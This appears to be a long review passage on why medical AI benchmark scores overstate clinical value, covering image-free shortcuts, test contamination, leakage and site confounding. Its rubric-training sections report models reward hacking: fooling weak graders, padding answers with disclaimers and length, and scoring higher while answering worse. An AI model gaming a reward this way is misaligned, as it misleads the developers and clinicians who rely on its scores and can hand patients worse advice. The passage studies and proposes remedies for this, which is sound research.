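MedGemma-27B was given no images, yet it scored higher than two systems that were. One of them, LLaVA-Med, answered "yes" to every question. The other, Mistral-Small, changed its answer about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label reversed.

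A text-only model's score depends heavily on the mix of questions. In one group of 452 questions, the finding was always present. MedGemma-27B tends to say "yes", so it scored 91.8% there, 4.5 points more than Gemma. It scored 46.4% on another group of 1,400 questions, where the answer was "yes" to 650 and "no" to 750. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also compared the models' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the questions that require the image. Gemma led MedGemma-27B by 10.4 points on this measure.

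When an X-ray was replaced with one that had the opposite label, Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. They may have misread some of the new X-rays, so this does not show that they ignored the image half the time. The image classifier, which had no text to use, also repeated about 40% of its correct answers.

The study also shows why removing an image can mislead. When the researchers replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal systems that used the X-rays gave only "no" answers to questions about findings. Gemma often responded that the photograph did not show a chest. Each system's accuracy then depended only on how many of the questions it answered had "no" as the correct answer. A real X-ray from another patient avoids this problem, though it may differ from the original in other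 ways, such as showing a chest drain.

For the 452 X-rays on which radiologists had marked the finding, the researchers also covered the marked area with a black rectangle. This changed 18–34% of the correct answers from the same three systems, compared with 3–10% when a rectangle of the same size covered a corner. Their term for the share that changed when the marked area was covered is the "causal grounding rate".

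A low rate of changed answers does not prove that a system used the wrong part of the image. Two radiologists who read 100 of these images changed only 38% and 13% of their correct answers when the marked area was hidden, because the rest of an X-ray often contains evidence too. The radiologists were still much more accurate than the systems, scoring 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases on which the systems scored 50–73%.

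### Do newer models gain more from images?

Early multimodal models often gained nothing from images. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* notes that GPT-4 Turbo with Vision did no better than its text-only counterpart on Japan's radiology board exam.

Newer models give mixed results. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 3D cancer scans. GPT-5.2 scored 12 to 16 points lower on liver MRI when a blank image replaced the scan. But on one set of lung CT questions, Claude scored 73% with a blank image and 56% with the real scan. The scans may have led it to wrong answers, or the text alone may have pointed to the right ones.

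Images helped much more in *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on real online consultations in China. Frontier models scored between 23 and 35 on text alone, and adding the patients' images raised their scores by 14 to 20 points. These models can therefore use some kinds of medical image. The gain seems to depend on the type of image and on how much the text already reveals.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

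One remedy is B-Clean, a method Asadi and colleagues used to remove every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 52.3% on the questions that remained.

B-Clean also removes sound questions. Suppose a benchmark's questions contain no clues to the answer outside the evidence, and three models without that evidence guess independently among five options. Each is right 20% of the time, so at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete all of these.

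The remaining questions are also unusual because their text tends to lead models to a wrong answer. Even with the images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, which is below the 20% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues built a filtered set of 1,000 questions on which text-only accuracy was 5.2%, far below chance. Low accuracy without images on such a set results partly from how the questions were selected, and does not prove that they test image reading well.

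Rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues cleaned. In both cases, the models that changed places ended within about two points of each other on roughly 430 to 510 questions, so their new order is uncertain.

*NeuroQA* (2026), a brain MRI benchmark, reduced the clues mainly by balancing "yes" and "no" answers, spreading correct answers evenly across the option positions and removing question templates that had one dominant answer. Text-only accuracy fell to 5.1 points above chance, compared with 24.2 on a benchmark made from medical textbooks.

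### Exams that contain only text

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored above 95% on Japan's national medical exam. Text-only questions have no image to remove, so researchers often change the answer options instead to test whether a model used the evidence in the question.

In 2025, Bedi and colleagues took licensing-exam questions from the MedQA benchmark and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A model that had only learned to recognise the usual answer would no longer find it. All the models they tested lost accuracy, but those designed to reason step by step lost less.

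Some of that loss would occur even without memorisation, because the new task is harder. The model now has to reject every disease on the list instead of just finding the best option. If it correctly rejects each of three wrong options 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. Exam-writers also seldom make "none of the above" the correct answer, so a model may have learned to avoid it. Testing doctors on the same altered questions would help show how much of the loss is specific to models.

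### Has the model seen the questions before?

The clues in ReXVQA work even on questions that a model has never seen. Contamination is a separate problem, in which the model has already trained on the test questions. Many medical exam questions are online, and models train on huge amounts of internet text. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that spot checks of its 298 radiology questions found some of them online, word for word or nearly so. A model could therefore have seen those questions in training, but the checks don't show that any model did or that its score benefited.

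The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on the test questions is to search its training data, but developers of commercial models rarely publish that data. Outsiders can instead give the model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest. An exact match on a long passage is strong evidence of memorisation. Failure to reproduce the text proves little, because the model may have memorised the answer but not the wording, or may have been trained on a paraphrase.

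Shuffling the options has a similar weakness, since it only disrupts memory of the answer's position. In one example from Gu and colleagues, GPT-5 chose "dermatomyositis" without seeing the image, and chose it again after the researchers moved it from option B to option E.

Asadi and colleagues found another possible sign of contamination. When given no images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two benchmarks if the prompt named the benchmark. The name may have helped it recall the questions or their usual patterns. It may also have helped simply by indicating the subject, as "MicroVQA" suggests microscopy.

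Questions written after a model's training data ends avoid most of these problems. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* includes such a check, using questions from an exam for laboratory technicians. But exams vary from year to year and contain few questions. Suppose a model scores 90% on 800 old questions and 86% on 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the drop could be due to chance. The new exam could also be harder. Comparing the pass rates of human candidates in the two years would help show whether the exam was harder, but not whether the drop was due to chance.

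Private questions are another option. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on US licensing-exam questions in a study by Vishwanath and colleagues, while OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, scored 89.6%. In the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that the general-purpose models might have trained on the public benchmarks the study used.

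In response, the researchers collected 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked an AI system during their normal work. Twelve physicians rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The three general-purpose models averaged 3.52 to 3.62, and the two specialised tools averaged 3.17 and 3.24. Contamination therefore probably doesn't explain why the general-purpose models ranked higher. The 97.4% could still be too high, because memorised questions can inflate a score without changing which model comes first.

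## What happens when a benchmark's marking scheme becomes the training reward?

A program can mark a multiple-choice exam, but not a reply to a parent whose baby has a fever. Many replies could be good, and a bad one may consist mostly of true statements. Developers therefore mark such replies with rubrics, and some now use the marks to train their models.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations between a language model and a member of the public or a health professional. Each ends with a message for the tested model to answer, and physicians wrote a rubric for each one. As Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and

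score = (points of all criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive points).

Negative criteria describe faults, so an answer "meets" one by making the mistake. A result below 0 counts as 0.

In one of their examples, a haemophilia patient was bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure despite treatment. The assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues were testing scored as follows:

| Criterion | Points available | Points scored |
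|---|---:|---:|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of 25, so the score is 0. Adding a dose would have raised the score to 20%, even if the answer still lacked advice to call for help.

GPT-4.1 normally does the marking, one criterion at a time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used this method on Google's AI Overviews, and about 70% of the 41,180 criteria it applied described content to include rather than content to avoid. OpenAI also collected physicians' grades on 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on a measure of agreement with individual physicians, while the average physician scored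 0.65.

Extra content can raise a score, as an invented case shows. Someone writes that their father has had crushing chest pain for half an hour. A short answer tells them to call an ambulance now and, while they wait, to have him chew an aspirin if he isn't allergic. A long answer gives the same advice and adds three paragraphs of background. A third answer is the same as the long one but leaves out the advice to call an ambulance.

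| Criterion | Points | Short | Long | Long, no ambulance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Says to call an ambulance now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Suggests aspirin unless he is allergic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists other symptoms of a heart attack | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Describes the tests a hospital will do | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains how to lower future risk | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | | 60% | 100% | 60% |

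The long answer gains 40 points for material that doesn't help the family during the emergency. The third answer could lead to the father's death, but it gets the same score as the short one.

### Training on the rubric

Rubric-based reinforcement learning usually uses GRPO, as ChexReason's training did, but the reward for each answer is the mark a grader gives it using the question's rubric. The grader has to mark a huge number of answers, so developers often choose one that is cheap to run.

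Reward hacking is a form of Goodhart's law in which a model earns more reward during training without doing the intended task better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using rubrics as the training reward for a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model twice on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. The two runs differed only in the grader, which was weak in one (GPT-4o-mini) and strong in the other (GPT-OSS-120B).

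The evaluation used a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong grader on 92%. The panel is also an imperfect reference, but in a separate check its members matched medical experts' pass-or-fail grades better than the weak grader did.

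This design separates two problems. A model may learn to fool the grader into crediting criteria its answer doesn't meet, or it may meet the criteria of a rubric that poorly describes a good answer.

### Fooling the grader

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. With the weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed the same rise under the weak grader.

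Part of that rise could happen without any exploitation. As a model stops improving, real new successes become rare, and the grader's random mistakes make up more of what is left. The scores on HealthBench, which used a different grader and physicians' rubrics, are better evidence:

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak grader | HealthBench score, strong grader |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
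| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

After step 200, the model trained with the weak grader lost about a fifth of its gains (a quarter, according to the paper's text), while its training reward kept rising. It still finished well above its starting point.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their medical and science runs. In 36%, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related statement. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about one-seventh as many.

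Better-written criteria might prevent some of these mistakes. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a model flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built from clinicians' chats, as combining several requirements. Splitting these criteria changed scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations but did not change the ranking of the six models tested.

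Deliberately adding a flaw to a grader gives the clearest evidence of what that flaw causes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary grader, then repeated the training with a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for praising its own answer, the model scored 36.1, lower than before training. Bonuses for particular words or for blessing phrases wiped out most of the gain, and the model never learned to exploit a bonus for a certain layout. A real grader's flaws may be smaller, but a developer wouldn't know what they were.

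### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader can't deduct points for a fault the rubric doesn't mention. In the chest pain example, the long answer could recommend a hundred times the right dose of aspirin and still score 100%.

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using a model to insert a single error into otherwise unchanged answers. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. HealthBench scores often stayed the same. The rubrics detected errors best when a criterion checked the specific fact that was wrong, which requires the criterion's author to have anticipated the mistake.

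Mahmoud and colleagues found that training makes this gap matter more. They compared the final answers from the strong-grader run with the untrained model's answers to the same 500 questions. With the rubric in front of them, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and the researchers repeated the exercise on HealthBench:

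| Quality | Original test, before and after training | HealthBench, before and after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56, 5.63 | 4.60, 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85, 4.00 | 4.78, 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71, 2.80 | 5.42, 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91, 4.82 | 5.82, 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76, 5.61 | 5.11, 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91, 3.89 | 4.64, 4.41 |

In head-to-head comparisons by GPT-5.4, the trained model kept winning on completeness, but its win rates fell below 50% on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. Those four rates fell further under the weak grader. The evidence is weakest for safety, because the average safety rating barely fell on the original test and didn't fall on HealthBench.

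The overall reversal was also milder on HealthBench. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of questions when judging with the rubric, and the untrained model on 57% when judging without it. HealthBench's rubrics may explain some of the difference. Criteria that reward including something carry 90% of the points in the training rubrics but 76% in HealthBench, where more of the points concern mistakes to avoid.

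Training lengthened the model's answers to the original test from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of points it earned for safety disclaimers rose from 26% to 60%, while the share for stating specific medical facts rose only from 21% to 34%. Disclaimers are easier to add because they fit any answer and don't depend on specific medical knowledge.

Length probably also explains part of the lower rating for factual correctness. The instructions gave the lowest mark to any answer with five or more false claims, however many true ones it contained. As the model met more of the criteria that reward content, the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed, but the number rose, so a patient reading the longer answers would still encounter more errors.

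All the judges here were models, and the researchers ran each training setup only once.

### When easy points replace the important ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the points is a large part of the problem. When points are added, a model can make up for missing an emergency by meeting several easy criteria, as in the third chest pain answer.

The study trained Qwen3-4B three times on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. To test the explanation, the study kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the grader combined them.

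| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of points, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the summed score raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in a long answer.

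The size of the fall depends on which model grades the answers. The scores in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agrees with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with each other. With another grader, from the same family as the training grader, the score fell from 78.0 to 69.8.

The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, because halving the length limit hardly helped. Answers under the lower limit were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't rule length out. But the ProRubric answers were even longer and did better, which suggests that the content of the extra text matters.

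### Three remedies and what they cost

ProRubric replaces a long checklist with two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the chest pain example, suppose the ambulance and the aspirin form one group and the background another. The long answer, which omits the ambulance, would then score 40%, below the short answer's 60%.

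The complete long answer would still score 100%, because the groups' scores are added up. That may be why ProRubric recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness and left the model well below its untrained level. ProRubric didn't reduce coverage in medicine, but it slightly lowered the score on a science benchmark that rewards exhaustive answers. Simple grouping and a single overall mark did nearly as well in medicine without rewriting any criteria.

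The same study found that supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, with HealthBench coverage close to ProRubric's. However, accuracy on MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. Using rubrics to select training examples may therefore avoid this failure but reduce exam accuracy.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, instead added a measure of precision to the reward, defined as the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. A rubric score resembles sensitivity (also called recall), since it measures how much of the desired content an answer includes, so they combined it with precision much as F1 combines recall and precision. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same medical questions that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

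| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length (characters) | HealthBench coverage | Preferred to the untrained model on HealthBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | 13.4 | n/a |
| Rubric only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 25.9 | 7.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 22.8 | 71.6% |
| Rubric and precision | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 25.2 | 74.1% |

The precision term lowered coverage by 3.2 points on the original test and 0.7 on HealthBench, a small loss if GPT-5.4's preferences are a good guide to quality. Those preferences were similar under a second set of judging instructions. A reward based only on which of two answers a grader preferred overall did almost as well on GPT-5.4's comparisons, but lowered coverage more. Adding two general criteria to the rubric, one for necessity and one for correctness, helped much less. The model trained this way won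 only 18.5% of comparisons on HealthBench, probably because two criteria carry little weight in a long checklist.

The third remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no criterion always earns reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark its answers to HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations. With the full rubric, the score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. With about half the criteria dropped, the peak was 31.5% and the later average was 30.1%, while the reward on the training rubrics hardly changed. Dropping 60% of the criteria, however, made the later average slightly lower than with the full rubric.

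Dropout therefore slows the decline without preventing it. Stopping at the peak would have kept more of the gain, but the training reward doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They show the model the rubric, have it write an answer, and measure how much the model's probability of giving that answer falls when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers unaided. In all four of their main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

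### The same problem in radiology reports

Developers of software that writes radiology reports faced a similar problem before rubrics became popular. They needed an automatic measure of how closely a generated report matched the radiologist's, and some used that measure as the reward.

The oldest measures, such as BLEU, count shared words and phrases. If the radiologist wrote "There is no pneumothorax", the contradictory sentence "There is a pneumothorax" shares three of its four words, while "Lungs are fully expanded", which is consistent with the report, shares none. Label agreement, the basis of ChexReason's reward, avoids this error because it compares conditions instead of words. But a tiny pneumothorax and one compressing the heart can get the same label. RadGraph F1 compares more detail, matching the findings that software extracts from each report and the relations between them.

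Using a metric as the training reward can reveal its weaknesses. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained on RadGraph F1 improved only on that metric and wrote very short reports. Training on each of three other rewards, including one based on word overlap, improved every metric in the comparison. *REVA-PO* (2026) found that RadGraph F1 can also give a high score to an incoherent string of common medical terms. There too, training on word overlap gave better results on the other metrics, so a more clinical metric is not necessarily a better reward.

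GREEN, which uses a language model to find errors in a report, has the opposite weakness. *RadMatch* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on GREEN made reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. In the paper's own test, repeating a report raised its GREEN score by 0.08. Repeating every report in the test set did not reduce GREEN's agreement with radiologists, because all the scores rose together. Measuring agreement with radiologists, the usual check on a metric, would therefore miss a flaw that a model can exploit in training.

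That check often uses ReXVal, a set of 200 reports on 50 X-rays in which six radiologists counted the errors. *RadRef* (2026) found that the number of errors in a report had a rank correlation of 0.55 with its length. A metric that only marked down long reports would therefore appear to track radiologists' judgment fairly well. To avoid this, *RadRef* compares only reports on the same X-ray. *CRIMSON* (2026) found that its own metric matched the radiologists' counts of significant errors most closely when it weighted errors by severity.

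Recent systems often combine several measures in their reward. *RadAgent* (2026), which writes reports on chest CT scans, still uses label agreement and the overlap in abnormal findings for part of its reward. The chest X-ray model in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) trained on a mixture of metrics, including one that counts clinical errors, and improved on a wide range of metrics. When the error count was left out of the reward, the model's clinical errors stopped falling during training. Automatic metrics also measured the model's improvement, so radiologists would need to confirm it.

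### Have clinicians confirmed the gains?

The five studies of rubric training described above all used models, rather than physicians, to judge the finished answers. Their best evidence of a real gain is on criteria that physicians wrote. With the strong grader, for example, the model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues improved from 21% to 32% on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not in its training data.

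Clinicians have judged some finished products. In OpenAI's review of GPT-5.5 Instant, described earlier, physicians favoured it over older models, but successive models differ in much more than their use of rubrics. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a deployment at Penda Health, a healthcare provider, in which clinicians using an OpenAI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That result measures the value of having the tool and can't be credited to any one training method. To isolate the effect of rubric training, clinicians would have to compare answers from the same model before and after that training, without knowing which was which.

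## How can benchmark overfitting be detected?

A lower score at a new hospital can have several causes, so developers need tests that distinguish between them. The table lists a test for each of the four parts of the gap between benchmark score and clinical value.

| Part of the gap | Test | Result that would reveal it | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck and test-set reuse | Score the unchanged model on fresh patients from the same hospitals | The score falls by more than sampling error can explain | Shortcuts, because they work on the fresh patients too |
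| Shortcuts and label conventions | Hold out a whole hospital, train a baseline on confounders alone, or vary the shortcut's strength in training | The score falls at the held-out hospital, the baseline does almost as well as the model, or errors follow the shortcut | Shortcuts that work at every hospital, and confounders that nobody recorded |
| A metric that omits what matters | Rescore the same predictions for calibration, net benefit and subgroups | The headline score rises while one of these gets worse | Harms and subgroups that nobody recorded |
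| Exploitation of the format or grader | Remove or swap the evidence, or have clinicians compare answers without the rubric | Answers stay right without the evidence, or clinicians prefer the lower-scoring answer | Memorised answers that the altered question still triggers |

To find out whether tuning made a model worse, developers also have to score versions of it saved during training.

Few developers run the more demanding tests. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues) examined more than 50 large models trained on biomedical data. About 31% had no robustness test, and only about 10% had been tested on data from an external site. The most common evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence because the datasets may share the same flaws.

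### Fresh patients from the same hospitals

To measure how much luck and test-set reuse inflated a model's benchmark score, developers collect data on new patients from the original hospitals, select and label the cases by the original rules, and test the finished model on them once.

Suppose a model scored 86% on its old test set of 1,000 patients and scores 82% on 1,000 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. But the new patients may be harder cases. Scoring a second model that nobody selected using the old test set helps check for this. If that model drops by one point, luck and reuse of the old test set probably account for about three of the first model's four points.

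For a claim about new patients, the sample size is the number of patients, which can be much smaller than the number of images or recordings. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short segments of brain-wave recordings from 30 people. The sample size there is 30. If segments from one person end up in both the training and the test set, the model can also score well by recognising that person. Repeating the random split many times only makes the inflated score look more stable.

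A paired bootstrap tests whether the difference between two models' scores on the same patients could be due to chance. The analyst draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then scores both models on it and records the difference. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Because both models are scored on the same patients each time, the difficulty of the sample largely cancels out.

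Ubaida and colleagues used this method to compare autism classifiers. The support vector machine's AUROC was 0.031 higher than the graph network's, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.065. If the two models had been tested on separate groups of the same size, the interval would have been about −0.02 to 0.08.

They also ran McNemar's test, which counts only the people whom one model classified correctly and the other didn't. The support vector machine classified 157 of them correctly and the graph network 113, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The graph network's threshold was poorly chosen, so it flagged more than half of the people without autism. Those errors count against it in McNemar's test but don't affect its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

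### Leave-one-hospital-out validation

If a dataset covers several hospitals, developers can look for shortcuts by training on all but one, testing on the one they left out, and repeating this until each hospital has been the test set once. The average score estimates performance at a hospital the model has never seen.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, checked how accurate this estimate is. They had 103,438 heart tracings from five sources, some of which combined several hospitals. They set one source aside and used the other four to predict the AUROC there, both with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes patients from all four sources in every fold, and with cross-validation that leaves out one of the four sources at a time. They then trained a model on all four, measured its AUROC on the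 source they had set aside, and repeated the process for each source.

| Model | Average error, mixed folds | Average error, one source left out | Typical size of error, mixed folds | Typical size of error, one source left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
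| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Mixed folds made all four models look better than they were. Leaving out a source removed nearly all of this optimism on average, but a single estimate could still be far off. For the ResNet, the error was typically 0.137. The averages are also uncertain because there were only five sources. The ResNet's average error of −0.006 has a standard error of about 0.06.

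The method can also slightly underestimate performance, because each test model trains on one fewer source than the final model will. This matters most with two or three hospitals, where leaving one out removes much of the variety in the training data.

*A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* found the same pattern in data from 18 studies of gene activity in patients with and without infections. Models scored substantially lower on studies not used in development than they had in ordinary cross-validation, but only slightly lower than they had in leave-one-study-out cross-validation. Choosing models by their leave-one-study-out scores also usually led to better performance on the unseen studies.

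Developers who choose a model this way still need a clean test of it, which a nested design provides by using some hospitals to choose the model and another to test it. Ubaida and colleagues held out each of their 17 sites in turn, compared four configurations on four of the remaining sites, retrained the best one on all 16, and scored it once on the held-out site. The whole study took about an hour on one graphics processor, so computing time is a poor reason to skip this step, at least for small models like these.

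### Leakage in multi-site brain scans

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches a model before the test. In October 2026, Ubaida and colleagues published an audit of an autism-detection program that combined brain scans with two screening questionnaires and had a reported accuracy of 0.999. The auditors reproduced the figure from the program's code, found five flaws and removed them in stages.

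| Evaluation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|
| As published | 0.999 |
| Questionnaires removed | 0.637 |
| Real model outputs used, and the test site no longer chooses the model version | 0.557 |
| Outputs combined without using the test site, and a better system reported | 0.646 |
| Scanner correction calculated from the training sites only | 0.632 |

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so almost three-quarters of the apparent advantage over guessing disappeared. Most of that came from the questionnaires. In all 1,054 records of the toddler questionnaire, the "autism" label meant a total of at least four on its ten items. In all 704 adult records, it meant at least seven, so a model trained on either questionnaire's answers only had to learn to add them up.

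Another flaw was that some of the program's "predictions" were random numbers generated from the correct diagnosis. This and using the test site to choose the model version together added 0.080 to the score. The score rose to 0.646 because Ubaida and colleagues switched from the graph network to a support vector machine combined with demographic data. The measured effect of each flaw also depends on the order in which they removed the flaws, so only the overall fall is easy to interpret.

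As a further check, the researchers held out three of the four largest sites, with 359 people, and trained on the other 14. The support vector machine scored 0.738 on the held-out sites, compared with 0.679 across all 17 in the main test, and they concluded that performance held up. However, the same type of model had averaged about 0.75 on those three in the main test, so those sites were easier than average. Compared with that score, 0.738 is a small drop, which the smaller training set could explain. All 17 sites also belong to one data collection, so this was not a fully independent test.

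### What a site probe can and can't show

A probe tests whether a model's internal features contain information about which hospital an image came from. The analyst freezes the trained model, runs images through it and records the numbers in its last layer before the diagnosis. The analyst then trains a simple classifier to predict the hospital from those numbers and tests it on patients whose images weren't used to train it.

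Developers can train a network to identify which source each medical record came from, then compare its accuracy with a baseline. Leinonen and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of a heart tracing from the tracing and the patient's age and sex, and it was right 96.9% of the time. Always guessing the largest source would have been right 42.4% of the time, and a network given only the diagnoses reached 62.5%. Differences in which diseases each source recorded therefore can't account for the result alone. Developers can run this test before training a diagnostic model because it checks only the data.

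Another method is to check which images a model treats as similar. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models that turn microscope images of tissue into features. In all ten, images with similar features tended to come from the same medical centre. Cancer type mattered more than the centre among an image's 50 nearest neighbours in only one model.

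A probe's ability to identify the hospital from a model's internal representations doesn't prove that the model uses the hospital in its diagnoses. Suppose a model reduces each X-ray to two numbers, *a* for haze in the lungs and *b* for the scanner's brightness, and calculates its risk score as 2*a* + 0*b*. A probe could identify the hospital perfectly from *b*, but changing *b* would not change any diagnosis. A simple probe may also fail to identify the hospital when the model stores that information in a more complicated form.

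In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier's diagnoses depend on which hospital a slide came from, using slides from two hospitals in each of four datasets. They trained classifiers on features from six pathology models and gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data. Halfway between no link and a complete one, for example, with equal numbers of slides from each hospital and for each diagnosis, the first hospital would supply 75% of the slides with one diagnosis and 25% of those with the other. The test slides had no such link, so a classifier that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy.

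In an experiment that varied how strongly the hospital was linked to the label, most classifiers used the hospital to predict the label when the link was strong enough. Two pathology models, CONCH and KEEP, held up well on a breast cancer dataset, and their features also contained the least information about the hospital. But averaged over all strengths of the link, KEEP's balanced accuracy was 86–89% on that dataset and only 55–58% on one for detecting cancer in lymph nodes, so a single robustness score for a model could mislead. The experiment does not measure how much a particular product already relies on the hospital.

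### Baselines that never see the disease

A confounder baseline is a model that is given only information that shouldn't be enough for a diagnosis, such as the patient's age, the scanner or the hospital. Its score shows how well a model can do on the benchmark without looking for disease. Zech and colleagues ran such a baseline when they ranked patients by hospital alone, and its AUROC of 0.861 was close to the network's 0.931. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites a similar finding that the scanner model strongly predicted hip fracture labels.

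In the autism data, a baseline that used age, sex, IQ, handedness, head movement and whether the eyes were open had an AUROC of 0.615. The graph network, which analysed the brain scans, reached only 0.648.

Combining the support vector machine with the baseline raised its AUROC only from 0.679 to 0.682. If the two had carried independent information, a good combination would have reached about 0.71. The scan model may therefore pick up some of the same personal characteristics as the baseline, although the method of combining the two models may have wasted information.

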